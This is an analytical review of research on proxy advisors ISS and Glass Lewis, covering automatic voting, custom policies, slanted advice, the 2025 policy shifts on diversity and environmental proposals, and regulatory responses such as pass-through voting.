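The theory assumes that all shareholders have the same goal, so every proposal has a right answer. That is plausible for a merger price but much less so for a resolution on lobbying. *Market for Proxy Advice* (2025) drops the assumption and lets shareholders differ in how they weigh financial and social returns. In that model, advisors tailor their advice to the average investor's preferences, and the result can differ from what fully informed investors would have chosen. The 98 percent in the table then has no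 clear meaning, because the right vote may vary from one owner to another.

The assumption that errors are independent is equally strong. Analysts at different firms read the same company filings and newspapers. If the filings misled everybody one time in ten, separate research could not make the majority right much more than 90 percent of the time. The Malenko and Malenko argument holds as long as researchers' mistakes are less alike than copiers' mistakes, but the loss from copying shrinks as researchers' mistakes become more alike. The model also treats the advice as unbiased. The University of Michigan's *Proxy advisers have inherent incentive to create controversy, study shows* describes later work by the same economists in which advisors can gain from slanting their advice.

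The main question is whether managers would do their own research if they couldn't buy the advice. Malenko and Malenko accept that if they wouldn't, the advice displaces no research and the advisor helps. That is probably the usual case for small managers, because voting well earns them far too little to pay for an analyst. Without an advisor, many would probably vote with the company's management, as 6 percent of fund families already do, and their errors would then be as correlated as those of ISS's clients are now.

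The largest managers do their own research even though they can buy the advice. By 2017 BlackRock had 31 people on its corporate governance team, Vanguard had 20 and State Street 11, according to a Financial Times report that Placenti quotes, and all three teams had been growing. Mid-sized managers could afford some research but may have decided that ISS's advice was good enough. Malenko and Malenko cite a finding that institutions downloading more of companies' voting-related filings were significantly less likely to vote with ISS. This could mean that advice replaces research, or that managers who already disagreed with ISS went looking for reasons.

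## What Glass Lewis's records show about owners who set their own rules

Outsiders who try to measure robo-voting see only the final votes, so they can't tell copying from agreement. *Custom Proxy Voting Advice* (Hu, Malenko and Zytnick, 2026) partly gets around this by using internal Glass Lewis records, which show which clients had their own voting rules and when each ballot went out. Nadya Malenko also co-wrote the theory that cheap shared advice leads shareholders to do less of their own research. That theory assumed that every buyer gets the same recommendation. Most Glass Lewis clients don't, which makes these records the strongest evidence against the simple account of robo-voting, in which investors all copy one shared recommendation.

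### Separating automatic votes from manual ones

The data cover 333 institutions, mostly asset managers, that voted through Glass Lewis's platform between 2011 and 2017. They cast about 4.8 million ballots for 25,046 funds at more than 31,000 meetings of US companies. Half of the funds held less than $2.5 million in the companies covered, and many are probably small accounts that a manager runs for a single client.

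Clients choose when the platform sends their pre-populated ballots, and most choose four days before the meeting. Hu and colleagues counted a ballot as automatic if it went out on the client's chosen date or four days before the meeting (six days for a Monday meeting), and as manual if it went out on any other day. By this measure, 64 percent of the ballots were automatic.

The method counts some manual ballots as automatic, because a person can also vote on the scheduled day. Funds that took only the benchmark policy offer a check, since all their automatic ballots should match the benchmark. Of the ballots the method classified as automatic for these funds, 95.4 percent matched, and the authors attribute the rest to people who happened to vote on the scheduled day. Only 74.5 percent of the funds' manual ballots matched. The date is therefore a rough but useful sign of whether somebody looked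 at the ballot.

The dates also correct part of the account in the previous section's company survey. Placenti wrote that Glass Lewis made little use of default voting, which is hard to reconcile with the 64 percent figure, but he was right that its clients' votes often arrive late. The rush of votes that ACCF (the American Council for Capital Formation) complained about also depends on the date the client picks. If the advice comes out two weeks before a meeting and the ballot is scheduled for four days before the meeting, the company has ten days to respond. Some Glass Lewis clients, however, choose to vote as soon as the advice arrives.

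### How many owners have a custom policy

About 80 percent of the funds had a custom policy. Nearly all of these policies were tailored to the client, and only 1.4 percent of funds used a ready-made policy from Glass Lewis's menu. Among institutions, 55 percent had a custom policy. This figure is lower because managers with many funds are more likely to write their own rules. Weighted by the value of the shares held, the proportion with a custom policy was about 90 percent.

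ISS's general counsel told a congressional committee in 2023 that about 86 percent of the shares ISS processed the year before were linked to custom policies. ISS was defending itself against the charge that investors follow it blindly. Outsiders can't check the number, but it is believable because the closest equivalent at Glass Lewis is 76 percent.

Like the earlier counts of robo-voters, the number of clients who used only Glass Lewis's benchmark policy overstates their weight. They made up about 45 percent of its institutional clients but held about 10 percent of the money.

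Custom policies sometimes departed from the benchmark. When funds with custom policies let the software vote, only 74.5 percent of their ballots matched the benchmark on every item, about 21 percentage points less than for funds without custom policies. Hu and colleagues found that even if they had misclassified up to 30 percent of the automatic ballots, custom advice would still have differed from the benchmark on roughly a fifth or more of ballots.

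Policies differ widely around the average. Glass Lewis rates how much each client customizes its policy as low, medium or high, and the table shows how often the automatic ballots in each group matched the benchmark on every item.

| Policy | All meetings | Meetings with an environmental or social proposal | Meetings with a governance proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark only | 95% | 96% | 95% |
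| Custom, low | 91% | 82% | 85% |
| Custom, medium or high | 67% | 51% | 54% |
| Ready-made | 51% | 33% | 39% |

Slightly more than half of the institutions with custom policies are rated "low", meaning they use Glass Lewis's benchmark rules with a few changes. But these tend to be the smaller clients, and those rated medium or high held 77 percent of the money.

A ballot counts as a departure if even one vote on it differs from the benchmark. Suppose that every ballot has ten items and that each departing ballot differs on just one. A fund that matches the benchmark on 74.5 percent of ballots then agrees with it on more than 97 percent of items, which is above the council's 95 percent threshold for robo-voting. If each departing ballot differs on three items, agreement falls to about 92 percent, below the threshold. The same fund could therefore count as a robo-voter in a study that compares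 individual items and as an independent voter in one that compares whole ballots.

Many of the owners who departed from Glass Lewis's benchmark may still have decided alike. On governance and on management's own proposals, most funds with custom policies gave management more support than Glass Lewis did. On environmental and social proposals they were split, with some more supportive than Glass Lewis and others less. Hu and colleagues never saw the custom policies, which are confidential, so they could not compare them.

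Clients with different rules still rely on the same facts. In *Custom Policy for Proxy Voting*, a page advertising the service, Glass Lewis promises to apply each client's guidelines using data that its own analysts source and audit. If an analyst miscounts the meetings a director missed, a client that demands 75 percent attendance and one that demands 70 percent could both vote wrongly.

### Deciding before the ballot arrives

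Hu and colleagues describe voting as a two-stage process. Before the spring season, the owner agrees on rules with the proxy advisor, often starting from the owner's published guidelines or a ready-made policy. When the ballots arrive, the owner decides which ones deserve attention and lets the software handle the rest.

Some of the rules are simple. Glass Lewis's benchmark opposes a director who sits on more than five boards, and a client can raise that limit to six. Other rules take more work. In one example from Glass Lewis's staff, a rule on board diversity could apply only to companies whose returns lag behind their peers'. It could oppose the chair of the nominating committee, or the chair of the board if the committee chair isn't up for election, and use different thresholds in different countries. ECGI's *Custom proxy advice and the architecture of shareholder voice*, an article about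 the research, says that custom policies "aren't passive defaults". This describes the diversity rule fairly, but it fits a benchmark policy with one number changed much less well.

The paper includes a small model of how writing rules in advance affects later research. A fund that votes for a proposal gains (*X* + *βY*)*s*. In a vote on a busy director, *X* is +1 if she would do the job well and −1 if she wouldn't, which matters to every shareholder. *Y* is 1 if the proposal has a feature this fund values, such as a board that oversees climate risk, and 0 if it doesn't. *β* is how much the fund cares about that feature, and *s* is how much the vote matters to the fund.

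The benchmark recommendation is an imperfect guess at *X*. A custom recommendation combines the same guess with *Y*. After receiving either one, the fund can pay for research that reveals both *X* and *Y* with certainty. Suppose the benchmark is right 80 percent of the time. After a recommendation to vote against, the expected value of *X* is 0.2 minus 0.8, or −0.6. If the fund's weight on climate oversight is 0.6 or less, climate concerns can never reverse the recommendation, and a custom policy isn't worth buying. The table shows how much research would be worth to funds with larger weights after a benchmark recommendation to vote against the director, with *s* set to 1.

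| Weight on climate oversight | No custom policy | Custom advice also "against" | Custom advice "for" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

In three of the four cases with custom advice, research is worth less than it would be without a custom policy, because the fund already knows about the climate oversight. The exception is the 0.30 in the top row, where the fund's concern about climate only narrowly outweighs the doubts about the director, so finding out whether she is bad at the job would often change its vote.

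In this example, that exception holds only for weights between 0.60 and about 0.67, although the model allows weights up to 1.2. The paper acknowledges that other reasons for looking harder at contentious ballots probably matter too. Staff have more time for a disputed merger if they don't have to read every routine ballot, and the platform lets clients with custom policies set detailed alerts, for instance for climate proposals or for companies in which they hold a large stake. Both explanations are plausible, but the data don't include alerts or staff hours.

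### Less attention to routine votes, more to contentious ones

The evidence that custom policies replace manual attention to ballots is fairly direct. Among funds that voted manually on fewer than a tenth of their ballots, those with a custom policy departed from the benchmark policy on about 20 percent of ballots, compared with about 5 percent for those without one. A custom policy produces these differences automatically, while a fund on the benchmark policy can depart from it only if somebody changes the ballot.

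It is harder to show that adopting a custom policy makes a given owner vote manually less often. Funds with custom policies voted manually 16 percentage points more often than other funds, probably because managers who care about voting tend to do both. Hu and colleagues therefore compared funds within the same institution and found that those with a custom policy were 14 points less likely to vote manually than those without one. For instance, a stewardship team (the staff who handle a manager's voting) might vote manually for most of its funds and leave a single environmental fund to a custom policy. However, only eight institutions had funds of both kinds, and the researchers caution against putting much weight on the result.

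Funds with tailored policies also voted manually more often when a meeting was contentious. The table shows the share of ballots each group sent manually.

| Meeting | Benchmark only | Tailored policy | Ready-made policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meetings | 21% | 40% | 4% |
| Glass Lewis opposed management on at least one item | 22% | 46% | 5% |
| Special meeting, held outside the annual schedule | 23% | 48% | 7% |
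| Meeting linked to an activist campaign | 21% | 56% | 6% |

These raw figures mix funds that hold different companies. Hu and colleagues also compared funds voting at the same meeting, adjusting for each fund's habits that year and its usual treatment of that company. When Glass Lewis opposed management, manual voting still rose 5 points more among funds with custom policies than among other funds. At special meetings, it rose 12 points more.

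A separate test covered companies that had only one contentious meeting of a given type during the period. Manual voting rose sharply at that meeting, with no upward trend beforehand. This is good evidence that some managers notice when more is at stake, whatever policy they use.

Funds with custom policies cast a larger share of their manual votes at contentious meetings, even when compared with benchmark funds that voted manually equally often overall. Lower activity among benchmark funds therefore doesn't explain the difference. But the tests don't establish that writing rules causes managers to concentrate on important votes, because managers who are good at choosing which votes to study may also be more likely to write a policy. Comparing the same fund before and after it adopted a custom policy would help, but Glass Lewis didn't keep that history.

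For the same reason, the paper had to label votes from 2011 to 2017 by the policy each fund had in July 2022. This is probably a minor problem, because only one institution changed its status between 2020 and 2022, and the gap between the two groups' automatic votes already existed in the early years.

### Would banning auto-submission help?

When the SEC was writing new rules on proxy advisors in 2019, it considered restricting pre-populated ballots and auto-submission to encourage investors to think for themselves. Hu and colleagues argue that a ban could have the opposite effect. A custom policy saves less work if someone still has to handle every ballot, so fewer clients would pay for one and more would use the benchmark. Staff would also have to spend time on routine ballots, leaving less for contentious ones.

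The extra work would be substantial for a small manager. The paper's totals imply that the average institution let software vote at about 260 US meetings a year. If each meeting had ten items and each item took 15 minutes to review, the work would take 650 hours, about a third of one employee's working year. Many managers would probably click "approve" without reading, though even requiring that click might have stopped the mistaken Dell vote.

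The objection is stronger against a ban on pre-populated ballots than against a ban on auto-submission alone. If the platform could still fill in the ballot, a custom policy would keep most of its value and the client would only have to approve the result. A rule could also require approval only for special meetings and those linked to activists, which together made up at most a tenth of the meetings in the data. The average institution would then have about 26 extra approvals a year, hardly enough to crowd out other research. Nobody has tried either kind of ban, and the authors acknowledge that they haven't weighed the overall benefits and drawbacks.

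### Control exercised in advance

The records mostly suggest that large managers have more than nominal control over their votes. Managers who chose their own rules hold most of the money, and those rules change votes on the subjects where investors disagree. By choosing the rules, these managers have used their right to decide, even if they never change a ballot.

The smaller clients on the benchmark policy look much more like owners who have control in name only. They sent about a fifth of their ballots manually, whether the meeting was routine or part of an activist's campaign. After allowing for differences between funds and companies, they responded somewhat to special meetings, but far less than funds with custom policies. Even the funds with custom policies sent 44 percent of their ballots at activist-linked meetings automatically.

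Manual voting is also an imperfect measure of how often someone considered the ballot. A clerk may click through a ballot without reading it, and an analyst who agrees with the pre-populated vote may let the software submit it. The 36 percent could therefore be too high or too low.

A more serious gap is that the data don't include the date on which a client last revised its policy, so a manager that rewrites its rules every winter looks the same as one that hasn't touched them since 2011. Owners who set rules in advance control their votes only if they still agree with the rules when they are applied. T. Rowe had its own rule on mergers, and it produced a vote that six portfolio managers had decided against. In records like Glass Lewis's, that ballot would have looked like a custom policy working as intended.

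Managers, not beneficial owners, usually controlled the voting rules. Funds within an institution nearly always voted alike. On average, fewer than 1 percent of their automatic ballots departed from the institution's usual choice, so the 25,046 funds represent closer to 333 decision-makers. Some clients with separate accounts may have set their own rules, but people who invested through index funds had no say.

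The findings may not fully apply to ISS, since its 86 percent figure doesn't measure how far its clients' policies differ from the benchmark or how often anyone checks a ballot. They will also be harder to update once Glass Lewis drops its benchmark policy in 2027. Every client will then have some kind of custom policy, including those that would have been happy with the standard one, and researchers repeating the study would have no benchmark for measuring how much a client's rules are its own. Mondaq's *Glass Lewis Abandons Benchmark Voting Policies* warns that the change may also move the firm's recommendations further out of public view.

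## Who shapes the default policy: ISS and its clients

At Glass Lewis, clients with their own voting rules held most of the money, but many smaller clients used the benchmark policy unchanged. ISS is the larger of the two firms. According to *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice* (2026), its clients are more than 1,500 institutional investors that vote at 50,000 meetings worldwide, so a change to its benchmark can change many votes at once. Proxy advisors describe their policies as "an aggregation of institutional investor preferences" (quoted in Câmara, Matsusaka and Shu, *Shareholder Democracy and the Market for Voting Advice*, 2025). If that description is wrong, clients who never look at their ballots have handed the decision to ISS, or to whoever influences it.

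### Voting as if informed

Matsusaka and Shu (2022), in *Does Proxy Advice Allow Funds to Cast Informed Votes?*, asked whether advice leads funds to vote as they would after doing their own research. Their standard was how funds voted after reading about the company. They didn't assume that every fund wants to maximize profit, because some investors will give up part of their return for social goals.

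The researchers counted a vote as informed if the fund family had downloaded the company's proxy statement from Edgar, the SEC's public website, before the meeting. The proxy statement sets out each item on the ballot, with the arguments for and against any shareholder proposal. Edgar's server logs record every download along with a partly masked internet address, which the researchers unmasked and matched to fund families. They used Shu's method to identify each fund's advisor from the layout of its voting reports. The data covered 6 million votes by 155 fund families between 2004 and 2017.

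Suppose that 30 percent of funds that neither receive advice nor download the proxy statement support proposals on lobbying, compared with 10 percent of funds that read the statement. Reading it seems to turn funds against these proposals. If 20 percent of an advisor's clients support them, the advice has moved their votes halfway toward those of informed funds. If 50 percent do, the clients would have voted more like informed funds without the advice.

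Those figures are invented, but the real ones followed a similar pattern. On nine of ten common topics, informed funds, which had read the proxy statement, were less supportive than uninformed funds, by an average of 24.5 percentage points. ISS's clients differed from uninformed funds in the opposite direction from informed funds on seven of the ten topics. Glass Lewis's clients differed in the same direction as informed funds on six.

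Across all proposals and director elections, ISS advised voting in the informed direction 47 percent of the time and Glass Lewis 54 percent. Random advice would do so about 50 percent of the time, so on the average vote neither firm did much better or worse than chance. The case against ISS rests mainly on particular topics, such as lobbying, where it advised voting the wrong way on 72 percent of proposals.

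Downloading a proxy statement may inform a fund or may just expose it to management's side, since the company writes the document and includes the board's recommendation. Matsusaka and Shu found that funds that had downloaded it were no more likely to side with management on directors or on management's own proposals, but were 8.7 percent more likely to do so on shareholder proposals. That difference is much smaller than the gaps on the ten topics. Still, lobbying proposals come mostly from shareholders, so some of ISS's poor showing on them may reflect management's influence on the funds used as the standard.

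ISS's clients may also have wanted different things from other funds. To account for this, the researchers compared each fund family's votes in the same year at companies whose proxy statements it had downloaded and companies whose statements it hadn't. The effect of reading was smaller but mostly remained. They also confirmed that ISS's advice influences its clients, who were 36 percent more likely to vote for a proposal when ISS backed it, after allowing for each fund's general leanings. This doesn't show that the clients would have objected to the result. The closest thing to an experiment involved 19 funds that changed advisors because another firm had bought them. Their votes shifted in the expected direction, but Matsusaka and Shu say the sample is too small for the result to be more than suggestive.

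### Why an advisor would favor some clients

Matsusaka and Shu think most funds pay ISS for its voting platform, which would explain why so many buy its advice even if it leads them away from what they want. Shu estimated that ISS charged an average of $69,000 for advice alone and $161,000 for casting the votes. The median holding in their data was 0.08 percent of a company, so a typical fund gained almost nothing from better advice.

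Socially responsible funds, which weigh goals such as cutting pollution alongside returns, had more reason to care. They advertise their voting records to attract investors. They could also sway other investors' votes by changing ISS's recommendations, because 16.5 percent of ISS's clients followed those recommendations more than 99 percent of the time. Matsusaka and Shu suggest that these funds pressed ISS to slant its advice, and that ISS could agree without losing its other clients.

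The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Socially responsible funds cast only about 5 percent of the votes in the data. Among funds that had read the proxy statement, socially responsible ones were 18 to 22 percent more likely than others to support proposals on the ten topics, and ISS's advice usually moved votes in their direction. But ISS's analysts could also have produced this pattern simply by sharing those funds' views, and the only evidence cited for the pressure itself is anecdotal. ISS's advice also didn't perfectly fit socially responsible funds, since reading the proxy statement made them less supportive too, by 7 to 8 percentage points.

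An advisor might slant its advice even without pressure. In *Information Bias in the Proxy Advisory Market*, Ma and Xiong (2021) modeled a monopolist advisor with no conflicts of interest and found that it still skews its recommendations toward its clients' beliefs or preferences. Catering to shareholders earns the advisor more than recommending what would maximize the company's value, according to the Society for Financial Studies' *Paper Spotlight*. The slant can also help the company, because shareholders who like it may buy more advice and make better decisions together.

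In that model the clients all want the same thing. Câmara and colleagues let them differ, and worked out which clients the advisor would favor. Each proposal has a social return *s* and a financial return *r*. A fund that puts weight *θ* on social returns wants to vote for the proposal when *θs* + (1 − *θ*)*r* is positive. Funds also differ in *λ*, which measures how much they care about their voting records and therefore how much they will pay for advice. The advisor applies a single weight, *α*, to every proposal. Its profit is highest when

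*α* = E[*λθ*] / E[*λ*]

where E means the average across all funds. In other words, the advisor uses the average of its clients' weights on social returns, but counts each client in proportion to how much it cares.

Suppose the advisor has ten funds as clients. Nine put a weight of 0.1 on social returns and care little about their voting records, so their *λ* is 1. The tenth is a socially responsible fund with a weight of 0.9 and a *λ* of 9. The advisor's best weight is then 0.5, far from the 0.1 that nine of its ten clients want. If a proposal has a social return of 2 and a financial return of −1, the advisor scores it at 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and recommends voting for it, although the nine funds would have scored it at −0.7. They still do better by following the advice than by guessing, because the advice matches their preferences whenever the social and financial returns are both positive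 or both negative.

If the nine funds cared three times as much about their votes, the advisor's weight would fall to 0.3 and the advisor would recommend voting against the same proposal. Under the model, the advisor's recommendations are therefore less slanted when the public pays more attention to how ordinary funds vote.

The model also predicts that two competing advisors will give different advice, since selling the same advice would drive the price toward zero. Between 2008 and 2021, ISS and Glass Lewis disagreed on 46 percent of environmental and social proposals but only 16 percent of governance proposals. Câmara and colleagues expected this pattern because social and financial returns conflict more often on environmental and social questions. They don't treat the comparison as a formal test, and two firms with different politics would produce a similar pattern.

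### The end of ISS's diversity rule

Abrupt policy changes make it easier to see whether ISS leads its clients or follows them. Until February 2025, ISS generally opposed the chair of the nominating committee, which picks board candidates, at US companies with no women on the board. According to Westcott's *ISS Suspends Consideration of Board Diversity Factors in U.S. Voting*, it did the same at companies in two broad stock indexes if the board had no racially or ethnically diverse directors. On February 11, ISS announced in its *Statement Regarding Consideration of Diversity Factors in U.S. Director Election Assessments* (2025) that it would indefinitely stop considering these factors, starting with reports published on February 25.

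In its announcement, ISS cited the Trump administration's executive orders on diversity programs, according to Akin Gump's *ISS Indefinitely Halts Consideration of Diversity Factors When Making Proxy Voting Recommendations*. But two large asset managers, including BlackRock, had already changed their own policies, according to Mondaq. This fits the claim that ISS's policy reflects what investors want.

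BlackRock, however, has its own guidelines, so ISS's change mattered most to clients that used its benchmark policy. A small manager's default vote on the nominating chair of an all-male board could go from "against" to "for" with two weeks' notice. The change also covered ISS's specialty policies, ready-made alternatives for clients with particular aims. A client that had picked one because it cared about diversity would have lost the rule unless it added its own.

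It is harder to tell how many votes moved. Nominating chairs could have won more support in 2025 because investors were becoming more lenient in general. Mayberry's *2025 U.S. Governance Post-Season Review* found that support improved for directors who sit on many boards and that investors seemed more relaxed about long tenure, neither of which involved ISS's diversity rule. A better test would compare votes on nominating chairs just before and just after February 25, only at boards without women, and separate benchmark clients from everyone else.

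Even without that test, the episode is hard to reconcile with the idea that socially responsible funds control ISS's policy, since those funds presumably wanted to keep the rule. If they had the most influence before 2017, either the largest managers or the federal government had more by 2025. A client that never looks at its ballots had no part in shaping the policy in either case.

The best evidence on whether boards then change their conduct comes from executive pay. Matsusaka and Shu cite a working paper by Felipe Cabezon, who found that advisors' recommendations made pay contracts excessively standardized.

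### Fewer endorsements for environmental proposals

ISS's support for environmental proposals also fell steeply in 2025, though the size of the drop depends on who was counting and what they included. The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes with Its Feet on Proxy Advisors* reported figures from Georgeson, a firm that works for companies on shareholder votes. IPE reported a count by the advisory firm SquareWell Partners, and the Society for Corporate Governance's *2025 proxy season takeaways* (2025) gave another. The table shows the share of proposals that each advisor supported.

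| Count | ISS, 2024 | ISS, 2025 | Glass Lewis, 2024 | Glass Lewis, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgeson, environmental | 61% | 15% | 25% | 19% |
| Society for Corporate Governance, environmental and social | 44% | 17% | 31% | 26% |
| SquareWell, sustainability-related | 39% | 7% | 26% | 21% (first half) |

On Georgeson's figures, ISS's support fell by three-quarters and Glass Lewis's by a quarter. Glass Lewis was judging much the same proposals, so its decline is a rough measure of how much the proposals had worsened. Most of ISS's decline therefore probably came from a change in how it judged them. The comparison is imperfect, because Glass Lewis already opposed most environmental proposals in 2024 and may have been rejecting the kind that became more common.

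The proposals did change. *Proxy Season Highlights*, on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that major investors complained that proposals had become more prescriptive and less relevant to the company, and gives the example of climate risk at software companies. On February 12, the day after ISS's diversity announcement, SEC staff made it easier for companies to leave proposals off the ballot. *2025 Proxy Season Review* (Cohen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) counted 24 percent fewer proposals reaching a vote in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier. But under the new guidance, staff considered whether an issue was significant to the particular company, so the change should have removed some of the least relevant proposals and left a better set on the ballot.

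Proposals from "anti-ESG" activists, who want companies to drop social and environmental commitments, also lowered average support, since they generally get less than 3 percent of the vote. But they don't explain the decline from 2024 to 2025. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2025 Proxy Season in 7 Charts* (2025) shows that average support for environmental and social proposals fell from 16 to 12 percent with anti-ESG proposals included, and from 20 to 16 percent without them.

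### Did the votes follow ISS?

According to Georgeson, average support for environmental proposals fell from 21 percent in 2024 to 15 percent in 2025. Matsusaka and Shu summarize earlier studies in which an ISS endorsement was associated with about 6 to 25 percent more support. If those are percentage points, and ISS withdrew its endorsement from 46 of every 100 proposals, average support should have fallen by 3 to 12 points. The actual drop was 6 points, so ISS's change could explain anywhere from half of the decline to all of it, though most of the earlier studies weren't about environmental proposals.

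Voting results sorted by recommendation also suggest that investors responded to ISS's change. In 2025, environmental and social proposals averaged 8 percent support when both advisors opposed them and 33 percent when both backed them. The Society for Corporate Governance says these averages were generally on par with earlier seasons. If investors had ignored the change, the proposals ISS stopped backing would have kept their old support and raised the average for the group that both advisors opposed.

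That pull might have been too small to notice. Suppose the group grew from 56 to 74 proposals, and the 18 newcomers would have kept 20 percent support if investors had ignored ISS. The average would then have risen from 8 percent to only about 11 percent. The averages would also have stayed stable if the newcomers were weak proposals that investors disliked as much as ISS did.

*The 2025 Proxy Season in 7 Charts* attributes the continued decline to large managers that do their own research, which were also losing interest. It seems most likely that ISS and these managers were responding to the same politics and weaker proposals, and that ISS's benchmark then passed the change on to clients who hadn't considered it. Individual benchmark clients' votes, unlike season averages, could show how many of them would have changed their minds anyway.

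Mishra (2026), in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus*, reports that average support for climate proposals rose from 12.1 to 18.2 percent in 2026, although ISS had just made its guidelines on climate less favorable. The number of environmental and social proposals on ballots fell from 239 to 162, so support may have risen because activists kept only their better ones. Mishra doesn't report how often ISS recommended support that year, so it is hard to say whether investors followed ISS or departed from it. Mishra, who is head of communications at ISS's parent company, attributes the longer decline in support partly to prescriptive proposals, better company disclosure and investors' fear of a political backlash, but does not list ISS's own recommendations as a cause.

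The theories of slant don't fit 2025 very well either. SquareWell found that ISS and Glass Lewis both opposed 98 percent of environmental proposals at S&P 500 companies in the first half of the year. The only exception was a request for the homebuilder Lennar to disclose emissions targets. In the model of Câmara and colleagues, competing advisors don't converge. *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice* proposes instead that an advisor slants its advice to make votes closer. But environmental proposals were already losing by wide margins, so the advisors made the votes less close by withdrawing support.

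Political pressure would explain the convergence more easily, and SquareWell suggests it as a partial cause. The White House order naming both firms came in December 2025, after the season, but House committees had investigated them in 2013 and 2023 and did so again in 2025.

### Who gets a say in ISS's policy

ISS reviews its policies every year and describes the process as thorough, rigorous and transparent. Georgeson's *ISS 2025 Policy Updates* shows the usual timetable: ISS published its new US rules on December 17, 2024, and applied them to meetings from February 1. It made few revisions. The year's most conspicuous change, the diversity announcement, came outside this cycle, eight weeks after the new rules were published, under a provision for exceptional updates when the law changes or a new issue emerges.

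Both companies and investors give the advisors feedback on their policies. In 2018 the Manhattan Institute, a longtime critic, complained that the advisors did not disclose how they evaluated that feedback or used it in their final guidelines. Without that information, outsiders can't check whether a policy aggregates investors' preferences or gives some preferences extra weight.

Even a straight tally of the responses would probably reflect mainly the views of investors who care about voting, since a manager that doesn't read its ballots is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire about how ISS should mark them. In the model of Câmara and colleagues, an advisor favors this same group. Many of these investors probably also have custom policies, so those who use the benchmark least may have the most influence over it.

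In *Other People's Votes*, Hu, Malenko and Zytnick (2026) take a more favorable view, arguing that investors help shape the advice they receive by choosing an advisor and customizing its policy. Clients who don't customize are protected mainly by being able to leave, which Hu and colleagues say creates "at least some competitive discipline". But a client that dislikes ISS's benchmark has only one other large firm to turn to, and that firm is about to stop offering a benchmark.

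### Glass Lewis gives up its benchmark

Glass Lewis announced in October 2025 that it would end its benchmark recommendations in 2027. It plans to base its advice on each client's own beliefs and policies instead. IPE suggests that this may have been a response to political pressure. If so, the pressure came before the December order, which was issued two months after the announcement.

There was also a commercial reason. A single policy aimed at the average client suits fewer clients as their views diverge, and Glass Lewis' *Where Shareholders Stand* describes a survey in which US investors differed significantly from those elsewhere on climate transition plans and biodiversity. A firm without a house view is also harder to accuse of pushing one.

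Câmara and colleagues extend their model to advisors that sell several policies, and the results give the change mixed support. With enough policies on offer, every fund finds one that matches its preferences, and votes are the same as if all investors were fully informed. With only a few, the result can be worse than with one. Suppose the investor in the middle puts a weight of 0.5 on social returns, and the advisor's only policy does the same. If the advisor replaces it with two policies, at 0.1 and 0.9, most investors may find a closer match, but the middle investor, whose vote decides the outcome, loses an exact one. Clients may also pay more than they would if independent firms sold the same range of policies, because a single seller doesn't compete with itself.

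The model depends on every fund knowing what it wants, but a small manager that was content with the benchmark may have no view on biodiversity. Glass Lewis will still need to give that manager a policy, perhaps by offering a menu, suggesting a policy based on the manager's answers to a few questions, or carrying over the old rules under the client's name. In each case, Glass Lewis's staff would write the options and probably decide which one appears first.

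## Attempts to return the decision to owners: review rules, voting choice and not voting

US regulators have looked for ways to make owners decide for themselves instead of relying on a proxy advisor's default policy. They considered requiring managers to review certain ballots, and later told managers they may stop voting altogether. Meanwhile, large fund companies began letting their investors pick a voting policy.

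### Making managers look again

In November 2019 the SEC proposed rules that would let companies respond to a proxy advisor's recommendations. It also asked whether an advisor should have to switch off auto-submission when a company disputed its advice. The client would then have had to act before the ballot went out, for example by opening the company's response or confirming the vote.

Such a rule would direct attention to the ballots that companies complain about, which aren't always the ones that most need review. It wouldn't have caught T. Rowe's mistaken vote on the Dell buyout, because the software voted for a deal that Dell's board supported. Companies would also have had good reason to complain more often if a complaint alone could delay votes against them.

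If platforms had switched off auto-submission, some clients would not have voted at all. Suppose a pay proposal is about to lose by 48 votes to 52, and ten of the votes against it come from clients who rely on auto-submission. If the platform switches it off and those clients do nothing, the proposal passes by 48 to 42. Inattentive clients would have stopped voting with the advisor only because they had stopped voting, and this would mostly have benefited management.

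The SEC's final rules, adopted in July 2020, did not restrict automatic vote submission. They were meant to give clients more accurate and complete information in time to vote (SEC, 2020). The SEC addressed automatic submission in separate guidance, the *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* (2020). It asked managers to plan for cases where, after they receive voting advice but before the deadline, they learn that the company has filed a response or intends to. If the response could reasonably be expected to affect the vote, the manager would probably need to consider it before voting. The SEC also suggested that managers tell clients how much they use automatic submission.

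This approach avoided the main danger of a ban, which Hu and colleagues think would push clients away from custom policies. But a manager learns about a company's response only if someone is watching for it, and the managers who rely most on auto-submission are probably the least likely to be watching. The SEC (2022) later rescinded some guidance to managers on proxy voting, and the surrounding rules were challenged in court.

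### Letting fund investors choose

Pass-through voting lets fund investors choose a voting policy from a menu instead of relying on the manager's judgment. The fund then casts each investor's share of its votes according to the policy they chose. If an investor owns one ten-thousandth of a fund that holds a million shares in a company, her choice decides how the fund votes 100 of them.

Vanguard runs the largest program of this kind for individual investors, called Investor Choice. On July 31, 2026, 507,000 investors with $151.3 billion were taking part, up from 82,000 with $9 billion a year earlier (Almazora, 2026, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*). But Vanguard also opened the program to many more people over the same period. It had 4 million eligible investors in the 2025 voting season (Vanguard, 2025) and 22 million in February 2026 (Vanguard, 2026).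 The table shows participation rates.

| Year | Eligible investors | Participants | Share of eligible investors | Share of eligible assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 400,000 | 6,800 | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| 2024 | 2 million | 40,000 | 2.0% | about 2% |
| 2025 | 4 million | 82,000 | 2.1% | 3.4% |
| 2026 | 22 million | 507,000 | 2.3% | 3.8% |

The participation rate has barely changed. At the 2025 rate, 22 million eligible investors would have meant about 450,000 participants, so wider eligibility accounts for nearly seven-eighths of the growth. Participation among investors in newly added funds may still rise, but the program has never attracted much more than 2% of eligible investors.

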